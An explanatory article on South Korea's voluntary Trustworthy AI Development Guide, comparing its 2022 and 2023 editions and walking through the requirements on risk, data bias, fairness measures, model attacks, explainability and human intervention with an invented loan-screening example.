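# Korea's Trustworthy AI Development Guide: the general edition and its revisions

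## What the guide is and how its editions differ

The Trustworthy AI Development Guide (신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서) is a voluntary checklist for teams that build products and services with artificial intelligence. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which funded the work, publishes it with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the standards and testing organisation that wrote it. The general edition, which covers any AI product, first appeared in 2022, and TTA revised it in 2023. Other editions each cover a single sector, with three from 2022 and three from 2023 according to the law firm Shin & Kim's newsletter *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023).

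The first general edition is MSIT and TTA's *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), where the final "안" marks it as a draft. It is mainly for planners, data collectors, model developers, software developers and testers. Business decision-makers and system operators are also involved, because someone has to set the product's goals at the start and decide whether to retire it if a critical fault appears later.

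In the opening note, MSIT and TTA call the guide reference material and tell readers to choose what suits their working environment, their situation and the purpose of their product. A few pages later, they write that practitioners can secure a minimum of trustworthiness by applying the items as they stand. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the minimum differs from team to team if each team chooses its own items, and the checklist marks no item as indispensable.

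### Why MSIT and TTA wrote it

In December 2020 South Korea adopted national AI ethics standards. MSIT (2020) announced them as three principles and ten requirements for everyone involved with AI, from government bodies and companies to users. Standards this broad give programmers little practical guidance. They state that a system should respect diversity, but don't specify which columns of a dataset to inspect or what to record about them.

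MSIT and TTA say that most ethics principles and standards available at the time, both Korean and foreign, consisted of abstract items written from an ethical point of view, which people developing products found hard to use. They wanted a list concrete enough for developers to apply without further interpretation. They were especially concerned with small and medium-sized firms, since a company with few engineers and little research money would struggle to define its own requirements and work out how to verify them.

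MSIT and TTA also point to four incidents. The only Korean one involved Lee Luda (이루다), a chatbot that Scatter Lab gave the persona of a woman in her twenties. In January 2021 it caused an outcry over hateful remarks about sexual minorities, breaches of privacy and sexual conversations with some users. They attribute these problems to how the company obtained its data and to bias in that data. The other three incidents are a fatal collision involving an Uber self-driving car, a fake video of Barack Obama, and "Norman", a model that MIT researchers deliberately trained on disturbing material.

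The guide's requirements only partly address the issues raised by the Lee Luda affair. Several cover data origin and bias, but neither edition has a requirement devoted to privacy. The 2022 text includes privacy among the risks a team should consider when planning a project, and a note lists it among the attributes of trustworthy AI still under discussion. MSIT and TTA consulted a separate Korean self-check list on AI and personal data, issued in May 2021, but a developer who wants detailed privacy checks has to look beyond the guide.

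### How they derived the requirements

MSIT and TTA began with engineering. They divided an AI service into four parts and gave each an aim for verification:

- **Training data:** is it free of bias?
- **The model and its algorithms:** are the results safe and explainable, and can the model withstand attack?
- **The surrounding system:** does it act on the model's results as intended, and is there a plan for when the results are wrong?
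- **The interface between people and the AI:** can users and operators understand what the system is doing, and does the design guard against human error?

MSIT and TTA then divided the life of a service into five stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model development, system implementation, and operation and monitoring. Published life cycles usually have six to eight stages, and MSIT and TTA based theirs on simplified versions of those from the OECD and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They warn that the order is partly for the reader's convenience, because real projects return to earlier stages, and a team may still be collecting data after launch.

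The third ingredient came from the 2020 ethics standards. The guide uses four of their ten requirements, those considered addressable through technical work: respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. Each requirement in the 2022 guide is labelled with one or more of these four. Transparency appears on nine of the fourteen, accountability on eight, safety on four and respect for diversity on three. The labels are a rough index at best. For example, risk management is labelled with accountability and transparency but not safety, although its explanation is partly about preventing accidents and loss of life. The 2020 standards are also no longer current. The government adopted new ethics principles under the AI Basic Act in August 2026, and PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026) describes them as a complete rewrite.

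MSIT and TTA then gathered candidate requirements from existing documents. These documents included the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, ISO/IEC reports on bias and robustness, a European telecommunications standard on securing AI, Google's design guidebook for AI products, and Korean guidelines for AI in finance. MSIT and TTA cut duplicate requirements and shortened the rest.

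Experts then reviewed whether each check belonged under its requirement, was usable by a working team, and incorporated both older and recent research. The reviewers included company planners, project leaders, professors, researchers at national laboratories and policy officials. MSIT and TTA do not say how many reviewers there were or describe a trial of the checklist on a real product. The review is therefore evidence that specialists found the items sensible, but it does not show whether following them leads to a better system.

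### From a requirement down to a single check

The guide has three levels. Each requirement is a numbered goal with checklist questions under it, and each question has verification items, which are the specific checks.

The last requirement of the 2022 edition, number 14, shows how the levels fit together. The goal is to explain what the service covers and who or what the user is dealing with. MSIT and TTA give the reason in a short paragraph: people misuse a service when they expect more of it than it can do, and a product with a human persona makes that mistake likelier. Two checklist questions follow, and three verification items stand under them:

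- **14-1:** Does the team provide an explanation that encourages correct use of the service?
  - **E-57:** Does it explain the purpose and goals of the service?
  - **E-58:** Does it explain the limits and scope of the service?
- **14-2:** Does the team make clear what the user is interacting with?
  - **E-59:** Does it guide users so that they clearly recognise that they are interacting with an AI?

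Both the questions and the verification items have boxes for Yes, No and N/A ("not applicable"), so a team can work at either level of detail. A two-page checklist gathers all the questions for a quick pass. A longer part of the guide covers the verification items one by one, with advice on how to check each.

### The publication history

The guide grew out of a government strategy for trustworthy AI, 관계부처 합동's *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), which the Korean ministries jointly issued on 13 May 2021. The strategy lists Lee Luda among the incidents that required action. MSIT presented the guide at a public seminar in Seoul on 23 November 2021 as one of three follow-up measures, alongside a self-checklist on ethics and a framework for teaching AI ethics in schools. According to Jo's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*, a director at TTA introduced the draft,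 and the discussants included three university professors and the heads of two companies.

The 2022 edition followed, with technical information as of November 2021. TTA translated it into English and attached the translation to its comments on the second draft of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2023 general edition came next. The exact publication month of both editions is uncertain.

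A crosswalk published in December 2024 matches the 2023 edition to the AI RMF item by item and lists all of the guide's requirements, questions and items in English (NIST, 2024). The 2023 edition is also the latest general edition found.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The table compares the two editions. It counts the 2023 requirements under the five stages of the 2022 edition, with governance and test planning included in the planning stage.

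| | 2022 edition | 2023 general edition |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 14 | 15 |
| Checklist questions | 27 | 33 |
| Verification items | 59 (E-01 to E-59) | 67 (01-1a to 15-2a) |
| Items on planning and design | 2 | 11 |
| Items on data | 18 | 19 |
| Items on the model | 13 | 12 |
| Items on system implementation | 14 | 14 |
| Items on operation and monitoring | 12 | 11 |
| AI governance | No requirement | Requirement 02, five items |
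| Test planning | No requirement | Requirement 03, four items |
| Confidence values | Requirement 09, five items | No requirement |

Most of the growth is in planning. In 2022 a team had to verify two things before it handled any data: that it had identified the risks and their effects, and that its countermeasures had reduced them. In 2023 it had to verify eleven. TTA added a requirement on AI governance, meaning the internal rules for a company's use of AI and the group that oversees it, and another on planning how to test the system.

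MSIT and TTA derived the 2022 requirements from the parts of a technical system, and a developer could answer most of them alone or with a few colleagues. Setting up a governance group, however, is a matter for a company's management. The item on that group, 02-2a, makes no allowance for company size, which fits poorly with the original concern for small firms. A six-person start-up can mark the item N/A or count its whole staff as the group.

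The item count works out as follows. Six of the 59 items from 2022 have no successor. Five of them, E-29 to E-33, made up the requirement on confidence values, which are figures showing how far a user can rely on a particular result. The sixth, E-55, was a check that the team records what share of its training data is new. Fourteen items are additions:

- five on governance;
- four on test planning;
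- one on whether a dataset comes from a trustworthy source;
- one on whether an open-source library is still active;
- one on defending the model against evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to mislead it;
- one more on explaining the model's results;
- one that arose when TTA split a single check of open-source libraries in two, with licences in one item and compatibility and security weaknesses in the other.

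That gives 59 − 6 + 14 = 67 items. Matching old items to new ones takes some judgement, especially for the items on explaining results, which TTA reworded heavily. If the items were matched differently, the numbers dropped and added would rise by the same amount, so the net gain would still be eight.

The number of questions rose from 27 to 33 for much the same reasons. TTA added nine questions: four on governance, two on test planning, and one each on open-source libraries, evasion attacks and explanations. It removed the two questions on confidence values and merged two about the history of training data into one.

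NIST does not explain why the requirement on confidence values was dropped. The 2022 text already included an exception for models whose confidence is impractical to calculate and a warning that the figures can confuse users. The guide still covers uncertainty in the 2023 item on human intervention, 12-1c, which applies when a decision combines high uncertainty with large effects. The 2022 version of that item, E-38, mentioned only problems arising.

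Other wording changes soften a demand. The requirement on abnormal data had "removal" in its title in 2022 and "inspection" in 2023. Inspection is the better instruction, because an unusual record may be an error or a rare case that the model needs to learn from. Item E-15 was about whether the team had excluded features that could cause bias; its successor, 06-2b, is about whether the team has mitigated their impact. A team that keeps such a feature and corrects for it would have had to answer No in 2022 but could answer Yes in 2023. These comparisons are between a Korean text and an English one, so small differences in tone may come from the translation, but the difference between "removal" and "inspection" is too large to explain that way.

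Every requirement after the first differs in number or content between the 2022 and 2023 editions, so "requirement 09" means confidence values in 2022 and defence against attacks on the model in 2023. The introduction to the 2022 edition gives 16 requirements, but the detailed chapters and the checklist both have 14; the higher figure may come from an earlier draft. The guide's English name also varies. It is "Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI" in the crosswalk and "Guidelines for Development of Trustworthy AI" in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools. The OECD entry describes the 2022 release but lists 15 requirements and 67 items, which are the figures for 2023.

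## Planning the project and preparing the data

The first six requirements of the 2023 edition cover the work from the first planning meeting to a dataset ready for training, and they contain 30 of the 67 verification items. NIST's crosswalk does not explain how to carry them out. MSIT and TTA's 2022 edition, titled *Trustworthy AI development guidebook* in English, gives instructions for the requirements on risk and data, but not for those on governance and test planning, which were added in 2023.

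To illustrate the steps, this section uses an example with an invented lender and invented figures. A Korean lender wants a model that reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. It has 10,000 usable past applications, 8,000 from men and 2,000 from women. The lender would also have legal duties, because loan screening is one of the "high-impact" uses in the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024. MSIT's guideline for high-impact AI operators explains those duties, which overlap with much of the voluntary checklist.

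### Requirement 01: managing risk

In the 2022 text, MSIT and TTA divide risk management into identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. The team repeats all four activities at every stage of the product's life.

To identify risks, the team starts from 13 keywords in an ISO/IEC document, among them fairness, privacy, data quality and environmental impact. These are too general to act on, so the team breaks each one into specific events. For the lender, "fairness" becomes "the model refuses women who would have repaid". The team then analyses what could cause each event and what could follow from it, including injury and discrimination.

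Evaluation means estimating how severe each consequence would be and how often it would occur. MSIT and TTA call the result the "ripple effect" and tell teams to deal with the largest first. They set no scale, and a team may add other measures. Suppose the lender scores severity and frequency from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

| Risk | Severity | Frequency | Score | Score after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
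| Biased refusals | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Misleading explanations | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Copying of the model by outsiders | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The lender starts with biased refusals. It corrects the training data, tests the model again and lowers the frequency score from 4 to 2. A wrongful refusal does as much harm as before, so the severity score stays at 4. The overall risk score falls to 8, and misleading explanations are now the top risk. Without the second scoring, the lender might keep working on biased refusals instead.

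The record for this requirement lists each risk, its causes, both sets of scores, the treatment and the evidence for the new score. The evidence matters most because a frequency of 2 is only a forecast before launch, often made by the people who built the fix. If the lender builds on an open-source model, it may not be able to examine the model's internal workings. MSIT's guideline advises such firms to check published weaknesses and concentrate on testing inputs and outputs.

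Multiplying severity by frequency can also rank rare disasters too low. A leak of every applicant's financial records might score 5 for severity and 1 for frequency, giving a product of 5, which is lower than the score for someone copying the model. A sensible team would treat some severe risks whatever their score.

The checklist itself has a larger gap. The AI RMF has a subcategory on deciding and documenting how much risk an organisation will tolerate, but NIST lists no equivalent item in the TTA guide. Item 01-2a is about whether the team has confirmed that its measures reduced the effects. The lender can therefore answer Yes at a score of 8, or even 12, without deciding whether that is low enough to launch.

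### Requirements 02 and 03: governance and test planning

Under requirement 02, the company writes an internal policy on AI (02-1a), forms a governance group (02-2a), makes sure the group's members have adequate training (02-2b) and supervises compliance with the policy (02-3a). NIST's matches link 02-1a to legal requirements, lines of responsibility and human oversight, which gives some idea of what the policy should contain. They link 02-2b to having people from different disciplines and backgrounds.

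A useful group for the lender would include someone from credit, someone from compliance and someone who deals with customers. A small firm doesn't need to hire new people for this. In its advice on the legal duties, MSIT allows existing staff to manage risk alongside their other work, though it recommends keeping the role independent of the development department. The lender should keep the policy, the list of members and their training, and minutes of what the group reviewed and decided.

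The obvious risk is that the group exists only on paper. None of the five governance items covers whether the group can delay or stop a project. A lender could still answer Yes to most of them if its group met once, approved everything and had no access to test results.

The fifth item, 02-4a, covers whether the company could get what it needs by improving, merging or retiring systems it rarely uses. No other planning item comes closer to the question of whether to build the product at all. In the introduction to the 2022 text, MSIT and TTA say that a project needs an answer to "Is it okay for this project to exist?" as well as to the question of technical feasibility. Neither edition has an item that directly addresses the first question. The guide also has no equivalent to the AI RMF's subcategories on a system's business value and potential benefits.

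Under Requirement 03, the team plans its tests before it has a model to test. Under 03-1a, it considers the real operating environment when choosing a test environment. The lender's live system will receive half-completed forms, blurred photographs of payslips and a rush of applications at the end of the month, so a test on a tidy spreadsheet would overstate the model's performance. Item 03-1b covers simulators for systems that need a virtual environment. It suits a self-driving car better than a loan model, and the lender could reasonably mark it N/A.

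Under item 03-2a, the team sets up a "negotiation system" to determine the expected output, presumably a procedure for agreeing on it. This is difficult in lending because the lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it has no correct answer to check the refusals against. Credit staff, lawyers and developers have to agree which applications the model should approve, which it should refuse and which it should send to a person. They have to do this before they see the model's results, because afterwards they will be tempted to call whatever it produced correct.

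The last item, 03-2b, is a user review group that checks whether people can understand and interpret the system. The lender needs applicants in that group as well as loan officers. A developer can easily judge "debt ratio contribution: 0.31" a good explanation because it is accurate, but an applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. The lender should keep the test plan, the agreed outputs with their date, and the group's comments.

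### Requirement 04: recording what the data are

Under requirement 04, the team describes its data in enough detail that others can use them or trace a fault back to them. MSIT and TTA point out in the 2022 text that a person who sees only cleaned data cannot tell what the raw data were like. The team therefore describes the data before and after cleaning (04-1a) and gives the rules it applied. These rules might cover size and quality for images, length and relevance for text, and volume and background noise for speech.

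Say the lender began with 10,400 applications and deleted 400 because the income field was empty. If 300 of those came from women and 100 from men, the cleaning unintentionally removed 13% of the women's applications and about 1% of the men's. Nobody could detect this from the remaining 10,000 records alone, but a description of the data before and after cleaning would show it.

The team also separates the training data from the metadata, which describes it, and writes a specification for each (04-1b). A recording's metadata might include the date, the length and the number of speakers. The lender's metadata would include the branch or app that received the application and the version of the form.

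If people label the data, they need training and written instructions (04-1d). MSIT and TTA set out the order of work: obtain and clean the data, decide what to label, choose a manual or automatic method and write the standards, then train the labellers and begin. The lender's staff might sort each applicant's stated reason for borrowing into categories. One labeller could file "my sister's hospital bill" under medical costs and another under family support, and the model would then learn from inconsistent labels. Written instructions with examples prevent most of these inconsistencies.

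Two items deal with where the data came from. Item 04-2a covers whether the source is trustworthy, and 04-2b covers whether the team has stated the source of any open-source dataset. MSIT and TTA also advise recording the dataset's version and construction date, because other users may later find errors and the publisher may then correct or rebuild it. If that happens, a link to the download page may no longer lead to the version the team used.

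Item 04-1c comes too early in the list. Under it, the team explains why it chose its protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex or age that should not unfairly influence a decision. The analysis behind that choice comes later, in 06-2a, so the team will have to return to 04-1c to complete the record. MSIT and TTA set no period for keeping any of these data records in their 2022 advice, but the lender has a legal duty to keep evidence of its safety measures for five years, which applies to all operators of high-impact AI according to MSIT's guideline.

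### Requirement 05: inspecting abnormal data

Item 05-1a covers plotting the whole distribution of the training data to look for errors, and item 05-1b covers detecting outliers, which are values far from the rest. Item 05-2a covers deliberate attacks through the data, such as planting false training records.

In the 2022 text, MSIT and TTA suggest histograms and similar charts for the first step and describe two techniques for the second. The z-score measures how many standard deviations a value x lies from the mean:

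z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

They give no cut-off, but analysts often inspect values with a z-score above 3 or below −3.

The other technique uses quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest quarter (Q1) and the highest quarter (Q3) of the data. The interquartile range is the distance between them:

IQR = Q3 − Q1

MSIT and TTA write that data outside this range are outliers. Taken literally, that would flag half of all records, because half of any dataset lies below Q1 or above Q3. The usual rule adds a margin and flags only values beyond two "fences":

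lower fence = Q1 − 1.5 × IQR

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

Suppose the lender's applicants have a mean annual income of 40 million won, with a standard deviation of 10 million and quartiles of 33 and 47 million. The interquartile range is 14 million, so the fences are at 33 − 21 = 12 million and 47 + 21 = 68 million. One record has an income of 400 million, which is a z-score of 36, probably because someone typed an extra zero. Another has an income of 80 million, which is a z-score of 4. Both are above the upper fence, but the payslip confirms the income of 80 million.

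Both methods flag both records, but neither shows whether a value is an error or a real high income. A script that deleted everything beyond the fences would remove the real 80 along with the false 400, as well as the record of a part-time worker who earns 10. The model would have no training examples at either extreme of income, yet would still have to make recommendations about such people after launch. The lender therefore has to inspect each flagged record before deleting anything.

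The z-score is also less reliable in small datasets, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among ten records, no value can have a z-score above 3, however extreme it is. An extreme value hardly moves the quartiles, so the fences are safer for small datasets. Whichever method the lender uses, it should keep a list of the flagged records, with its decision on each one and the reason.

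In the Korean original, but not the English version, MSIT and TTA make an exception for teams that use a pre-trained model. These teams can keep their error checks to a minimum, because errors in the additional data may have less effect. This is risky for the lender, since its additional data would be its own lending history, which is what the model has to learn from.

### Requirement 06: removing bias from the data

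Requirement 06 is the longest of the six, with ten items. The first three cover how the team collects data. People bring their own assumptions to the work, so in the 2022 text MSIT and TTA recommend written collection rules, collectors from varied backgrounds and enough reviewers to correct mistakes. Equipment can also cause bias. A camera with poor resolution or colour may make it hard to tell a person's age or race, and a team that uses only one device gets only the data that device can capture. Using several devices helps, but the team must then do more cleaning to make the data consistent. The lender has a mild version of this problem if applicants photograph their payslips, because cheaper phones take worse pictures and their owners may have lower incomes.

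The next three items are about features, the pieces of information that the model uses. MSIT and TTA reproduce a list of protected attributes from an ISO/IEC document on bias and describe them as features that training should not reflect. The list includes age, gender, race, disability and income. A lender cannot sensibly assess a loan without knowing the applicant's income, so the advice cannot work as a rule to delete everything on the list.

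Deletion can also fail when it looks easy. Suppose the lender removes the column for sex but keeps one for career breaks. Half of its 2,000 female applicants have taken a break, compared with 400 of its 8,000 male applicants. A model that refuses everyone with a career break doesn't use sex as an input, yet it refuses 50% of the women and 5% of the men. The career break is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries much of the same information as the forbidden one.

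Two pieces of the 2022 advice do little against proxies. To analyse protected attributes, MSIT and TTA suggest changing part of the data and watching how the results change, for example with Google's What-If Tool. If the lender changes an applicant's recorded sex from female to male, the recommendation stays the same because the model does not use that column, so the test would find nothing wrong. For item E-15, on excluding features that can cause bias, they suggest standard feature selection methods, which keep the features that correlate strongly or give good performance. These methods may therefore keep a proxy, since it may predict past decisions very well, especially if past loan officers were biased in the same way.

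Item 06-2b, the 2023 successor to E-15, works better here because mitigating a feature's impact requires attention to the results. The lender could test whether career breaks still predict default once it knows an applicant's current income, drop the feature if they don't, and compare refusal rates for men and women before and after. For that comparison, it has to keep the sex column for testing, outside the model's inputs. If it deleted the column altogether, following the 2022 advice, it could not detect a gap in refusal rates. However, item 06-2b specifies no fairness measure or acceptable gap, so a small improvement could be enough for a Yes.

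Item 06-2c is a check against removing too many features. In 2022, MSIT and TTA warned that excessive selection can itself cause bias, particularly when a team selects features using all of its data before cross-validation, a method that repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing. The test data has then already influenced the choice of features, so the model's scores come out too high. This is bias in the statistical sense of a distorted estimate, which is a different problem from unfair treatment of women, but the 2022 advice uses the same word for both.

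Three items cover clear labelling standards, diverse labellers and diverse reviewers. MSIT and TTA suggest recruiting labellers through crowdsourcing, then surveying their backgrounds to check whether the group is varied. The 2023 items on labellers and reviewers are only about whether the team "made an effort" to recruit diverse people, so a team can satisfy both items without succeeding. Diverse labellers will still all produce the same skewed labels if their instructions are skewed. And if the lender uses its past approvals and refusals as labels, the bias is in the records before any labeller sees them.

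The last item, 06-4a, is about sampling. MSIT and TTA give stratified sampling as their example: divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw from each one separately. With the same sampling rate throughout, the number drawn from a group is:

group's sample = total sample × (group size / population size)

For a sample of 1,000 from the lender's 10,000 applications, that gives 1,000 × 8,000 / 10,000 = 800 men and 1,000 × 2,000 / 10,000 = 200 women. A simple random sample would include about 200 women on average, but the number would often be a dozen higher or lower. The team records how and by what criteria it divided the population, whether the sampling rate was the same for each group, and what the final sample contained.

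Stratified sampling preserves the proportions in the data, including their imbalance. In a sample of 200 women and 800 men, the estimated refusal rate is about twice as uncertain for women as for men if the true rates are similar. The lender might prefer to draw 500 of each when it tests for bias, and weight the results when it needs an overall figure. MSIT and TTA allow different sampling rates if the person in charge can justify them.

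In the Korean text, MSIT and TTA also let a team check only a sample of its data when checking all of it is unrealistic, as with a very large model, or when someone has already reviewed the data for bias. Even a perfect sample of the lender's 10,000 records would represent only people who applied, leaving out anyone who didn't apply because they expected to be refused.

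## Building the model, explaining its results and keeping people in control

With its data ready, the lender can build the model. Requirements 07 to 15 of the 2023 edition cover the rest of the work, up to running the service, and contain the other 37 verification items. As before, the items come from NIST's crosswalk, and the advice comes from MSIT and TTA's 2022 text.

Requirement 07 covers open-source libraries, the free software components that most AI teams build on. The team checks that each library is still active (07-1a), that the team is complying with its licence (07-2a), and that the version in use is compatible with the team's other software and has no known security weakness (07-2b). The team needs to repeat these checks because a new version can break compatibility and someone may find a weakness in an old one.

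### Requirement 08: removing bias from the model

A model can learn the bias left in its data and amplify it, so MSIT and TTA recommend correcting the model as well as the data. They list nine techniques for use before, during or after training. Before training, the lender could give some records more weight or correct labels it believes are wrong. During training, it could add a penalty for bias to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. After training, it could adjust results close to the line between approval and refusal.

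MSIT and TTA tell teams to choose techniques that suit the model and its task, which leaves the lender to choose between techniques that can conflict. Adjusting borderline results in favour of women, for instance, means using an applicant's sex to decide a loan, while "variable blinding", another technique on the same list, is meant to stop the model from responding to sensitive characteristics at all.

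To find out whether a technique worked, the team needs a measure of fairness (08-1b). The 2022 text lists five families:

| Family | What it compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | How often each group gets the favourable result | Demographic parity, disparate impact |
| Confusion matrix | Correct and incorrect results in each group | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| Score | Average scores of people with the same true outcome in different groups | Balance for the positive or negative class |
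| Counterfactual | One person's result with a protected attribute changed | Counterfactual fairness |
| Individual | How evenly the model treats individuals | Generalised entropy index, Theil index |

Suppose the lender tests its model on the sample of 800 men and 200 women it drew earlier:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 480 of 800 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Approved, of creditworthy applicants | 425 of 500 (85%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
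| Approved, of other applicants | 55 of 300 (18%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

Disparate impact is the ratio of the two overall approval rates, 45 / 60 = 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb from US hiring guidelines, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. Equal opportunity compares only creditworthy applicants, and the model approves 85% of both men and women, so there is no gap. Equalised odds also compares applicants who are not creditworthy. The model fails that measure because it approves 18% of men in that group but only 5% of women.

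To close the first gap and match the men's 60% approval rate, the model would have to approve 120 women, 30 more than it does now. Only 15 creditworthy women are still without a loan, so at least 15 of the extra loans would go to women the lender expects to default. Some of them would end up with debts they can't repay.

The equal opportunity figure is also less reliable than it looks, because for past refusals only the lender's own staff judged who was creditworthy. If they held women to a stricter standard, the sample contains more than 100 creditworthy women, and the true approval rate among them may be well below 85%. The ratio of 0.75 doesn't depend on the staff's judgement.

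MSIT and TTA set no pass mark for any of these measures, and item 08-1b only covers whether the team has selected indicators and is managing them. The lender could run every test, keep only the one that shows no gap, and still answer Yes. It should choose its main measure and an acceptable gap before testing, write down why, and report the other results too.

### Requirement 09 and item 05-2a: defending against attacks

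The guide covers poisoning (false training data), evasion (slightly altered inputs) and extraction attacks, in which someone sends the model many inputs and uses the answers to build a copy or work out its internal settings. The 2023 edition covers evasion in both item 05-2a, alongside poisoning, and item 09-2a, so one set of records on evasion can support the answers to both items.

MSIT and TTA name three main defences against poisoning and evasion:

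- Adversarial training adds manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. MSIT and TTA warn that it is unreliable without enough examples of enough different kinds.
- Gradient masking hides information that attackers use to choose their changes.
- Feature squeezing usually means removing fine detail from an input so that tiny changes disappear. Under this name, however, MSIT and TTA describe a second model that detects manipulated inputs, and a group of models working together.

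These defences work mostly against evasion attacks. If a fraudster submits hundreds of invented applications to influence the next round of training, hiding the model's gradient will not keep those applications out of the training data. The lender would do better to verify new records before training on them and to compare the retrained model with the old one.

Gradient masking is a weak defence even against evasion. The gradient measures how the model's result responds to a small change in each input, so an attacker can use it to find the change that affects the result most. Masking hides the gradient, and a related method called distillation makes it too small to help the attacker much. Neither method necessarily corrects the errors that the attacker wants to exploit.

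An attacker who can't see the gradient can copy the model, use the copy's gradient to design altered inputs, and try them on the original. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. In a 2016 experiment that MSIT and TTA describe, researchers needed only 650 queries and 70 seconds to reproduce a simple model on Amazon's cloud service. An attacker could copy a larger model the same way, but it would take more effort.

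A lender that tests a masked model only with gradient-based attacks may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. The lender should also attack the model through a copy and through repeated queries. Item 09-2a covers only whether the team has implemented a defence, so masking alone would be enough for a Yes.

To counter extraction (09-1a), MSIT and TTA suggest limiting the number of queries, using machine learning to spot suspicious ones, and blurring results near the decision boundary. A limit of five queries a day per account would stretch those 650 queries over 130 days, but someone with 130 accounts could still finish in one day. In lending, blurring would make decisions less accurate for borderline applicants, a drawback that MSIT and TTA do not discuss. The lender could keep the numerical scores private instead.

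### Requirements 10 and 13: explaining the results

A team should first decide whether a result needs an explanation, although this item (10-3a) comes near the end of requirement 10. An applicant who has been refused a loan, for example, clearly needs one. The team then looks for a suitable method of explainable AI (XAI), which shows what led a model to its result (10-1a).

LIME, one of several methods MSIT and TTA compare, needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the supplier keeps the model secret. It makes many slightly altered versions of one application, records the model's result for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula gives the approximate weight of each feature for that applicant. MSIT and TTA criticize LIME for explaining the model only indirectly and in units that vary from case to case.

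Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), traces a result back through the layers of a neural network. It requires access to the model's internals, and its heatmaps show which parts of the input contributed to the result but not what concept the model had learned. Rule extraction turns the network into a decision tree that people can follow, but loses some of the network's information.

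Suppose the model gives a woman a score of 0.42 and the lender approves applications at 0.50. LIME estimates that her existing debt lowered the score by 0.12 and her career break by 0.06. Without the debt she would score about 0.54 and get the loan. Since these are estimates, the lender should run the model again with a lower debt before telling her that paying it off would help. The second figure is also useful, because it shows that career breaks, a possible proxy for sex, still affect the model's results.

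If no XAI method fits, the team needs an alternative (10-1b). MSIT and TTA suggest testing the system and explaining the results. The tests they list include repeated runs in the live environment, counterfactual fairness tests and a comparison of error rates between subgroups. Such tests can give people good reason to trust the system in general, but a refused loan applicant cannot learn from them why she was refused. MSIT and TTA do not suggest using a simpler model that people can read directly, although this is often realistic for loan decisions.

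Item 10-2a covers what the 2022 text calls a fact sheet, a document describing the model and its development. It is meant to give each reader the relevant facts without publishing the algorithm. Managers need the system's purpose, developers need the data specifications and training settings, testers need the test data and results, and operators need to know which conditions make the model perform worse. The lender's test results should include all three fairness figures.

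Requirement 13 is about whether users understand the explanation. The team considers users' age, disabilities and knowledge (13-1a), then sets criteria for judging explanations (13-2a). MSIT and TTA suggest clarity, specificity, appropriateness and accuracy. "Your loan repayments take up 45% of your monthly income" would meet these criteria better than a feature name with a decimal. The explanation also has to appear at the right place and time (13-2d), which in this case means alongside the refusal.

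One suggested accuracy check is whether the explanation matches the internal algorithm exactly. A LIME explanation can't pass that check, since it is an approximation by design. For a product with ordinary users, the lender could use a more practical test by showing applicants the explanation, asking what they would change before reapplying, and running the model with that change. User surveys (13-2e) can show whether people like an explanation, but people may like a misleading one.

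### Confidence values in the 2022 edition

In the requirement that TTA later dropped, MSIT and TTA define a confidence value as a combination of the model's performance, such as its precision, and its uncertainty. To estimate uncertainty, the team runs the same input through several versions of the model and calculates how much the results vary:

variance = [(p₁ − mean)² + ... + (pₙ − mean)²] / n

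Here p₁ to pₙ are the results from n versions. Dropout can produce these versions by randomly removing parts of a neural network on each run. If five versions give an applicant scores of 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, the mean is 0.60 and the variance is 0.0008.

The team then decides what different levels of confidence mean and what should happen when confidence is low. One of the examples is a smart speaker that answers "I'm not sure what you mean."

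MSIT and TTA warn that confidence values of 85.8% and 87.0% for two options may leave a user unsure which to choose, and that a value of 100% may lead people to accept the result blindly. They therefore advise against showing very high or very low values. The advice against showing very low values is doubtful, because a loan officer most needs a warning when confidence is very low. It is also hard to reconcile with item E-31 of the same edition, under which the team provides the value when performance is at or below a threshold. Plain words such as "the model is unreliable for this application" would avoid both problems.

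### Requirements 11 and 12: the interface, safe mode and human intervention

Bias can also enter through the code and screens around the model. Under requirement 11, the team checks for coding faults, such as skipping a category of data (11-1a), and for interfaces that steer people's choices (11-1b). If the lender's screen lists applications from the highest score to the lowest, officers may pay less attention to the people at the bottom.

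Requirement 12 covers what happens when something goes wrong. In safe mode, a system may stop, return to its starting state, refuse a malicious input, decline to decide or call in a person. The team writes a policy for these exceptions (12-1a), and MSIT and TTA add that users should learn why the system stopped and what it is doing about the problem. For the lender, the safe response to a fault is to pass the application to a loan officer, because an automatic refusal harms the applicant.

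The team also adds security measures such as separating important modules (12-1b) and prepares for users' mistakes (12-1d). A form that displays "Did you mean 40 million won?" when someone enters 400 million would have caught the typing error in the training data.

Item 12-1c covers human intervention when a decision has both a "significant ripple effect" and "high uncertainty". MSIT and TTA's example is a self-driving car that cannot clearly identify an object ahead and hands control to the driver. The rule makes sense for cases where the model's output is uncertain, but it misses cases where the output is wrong and the model assigns it low uncertainty.

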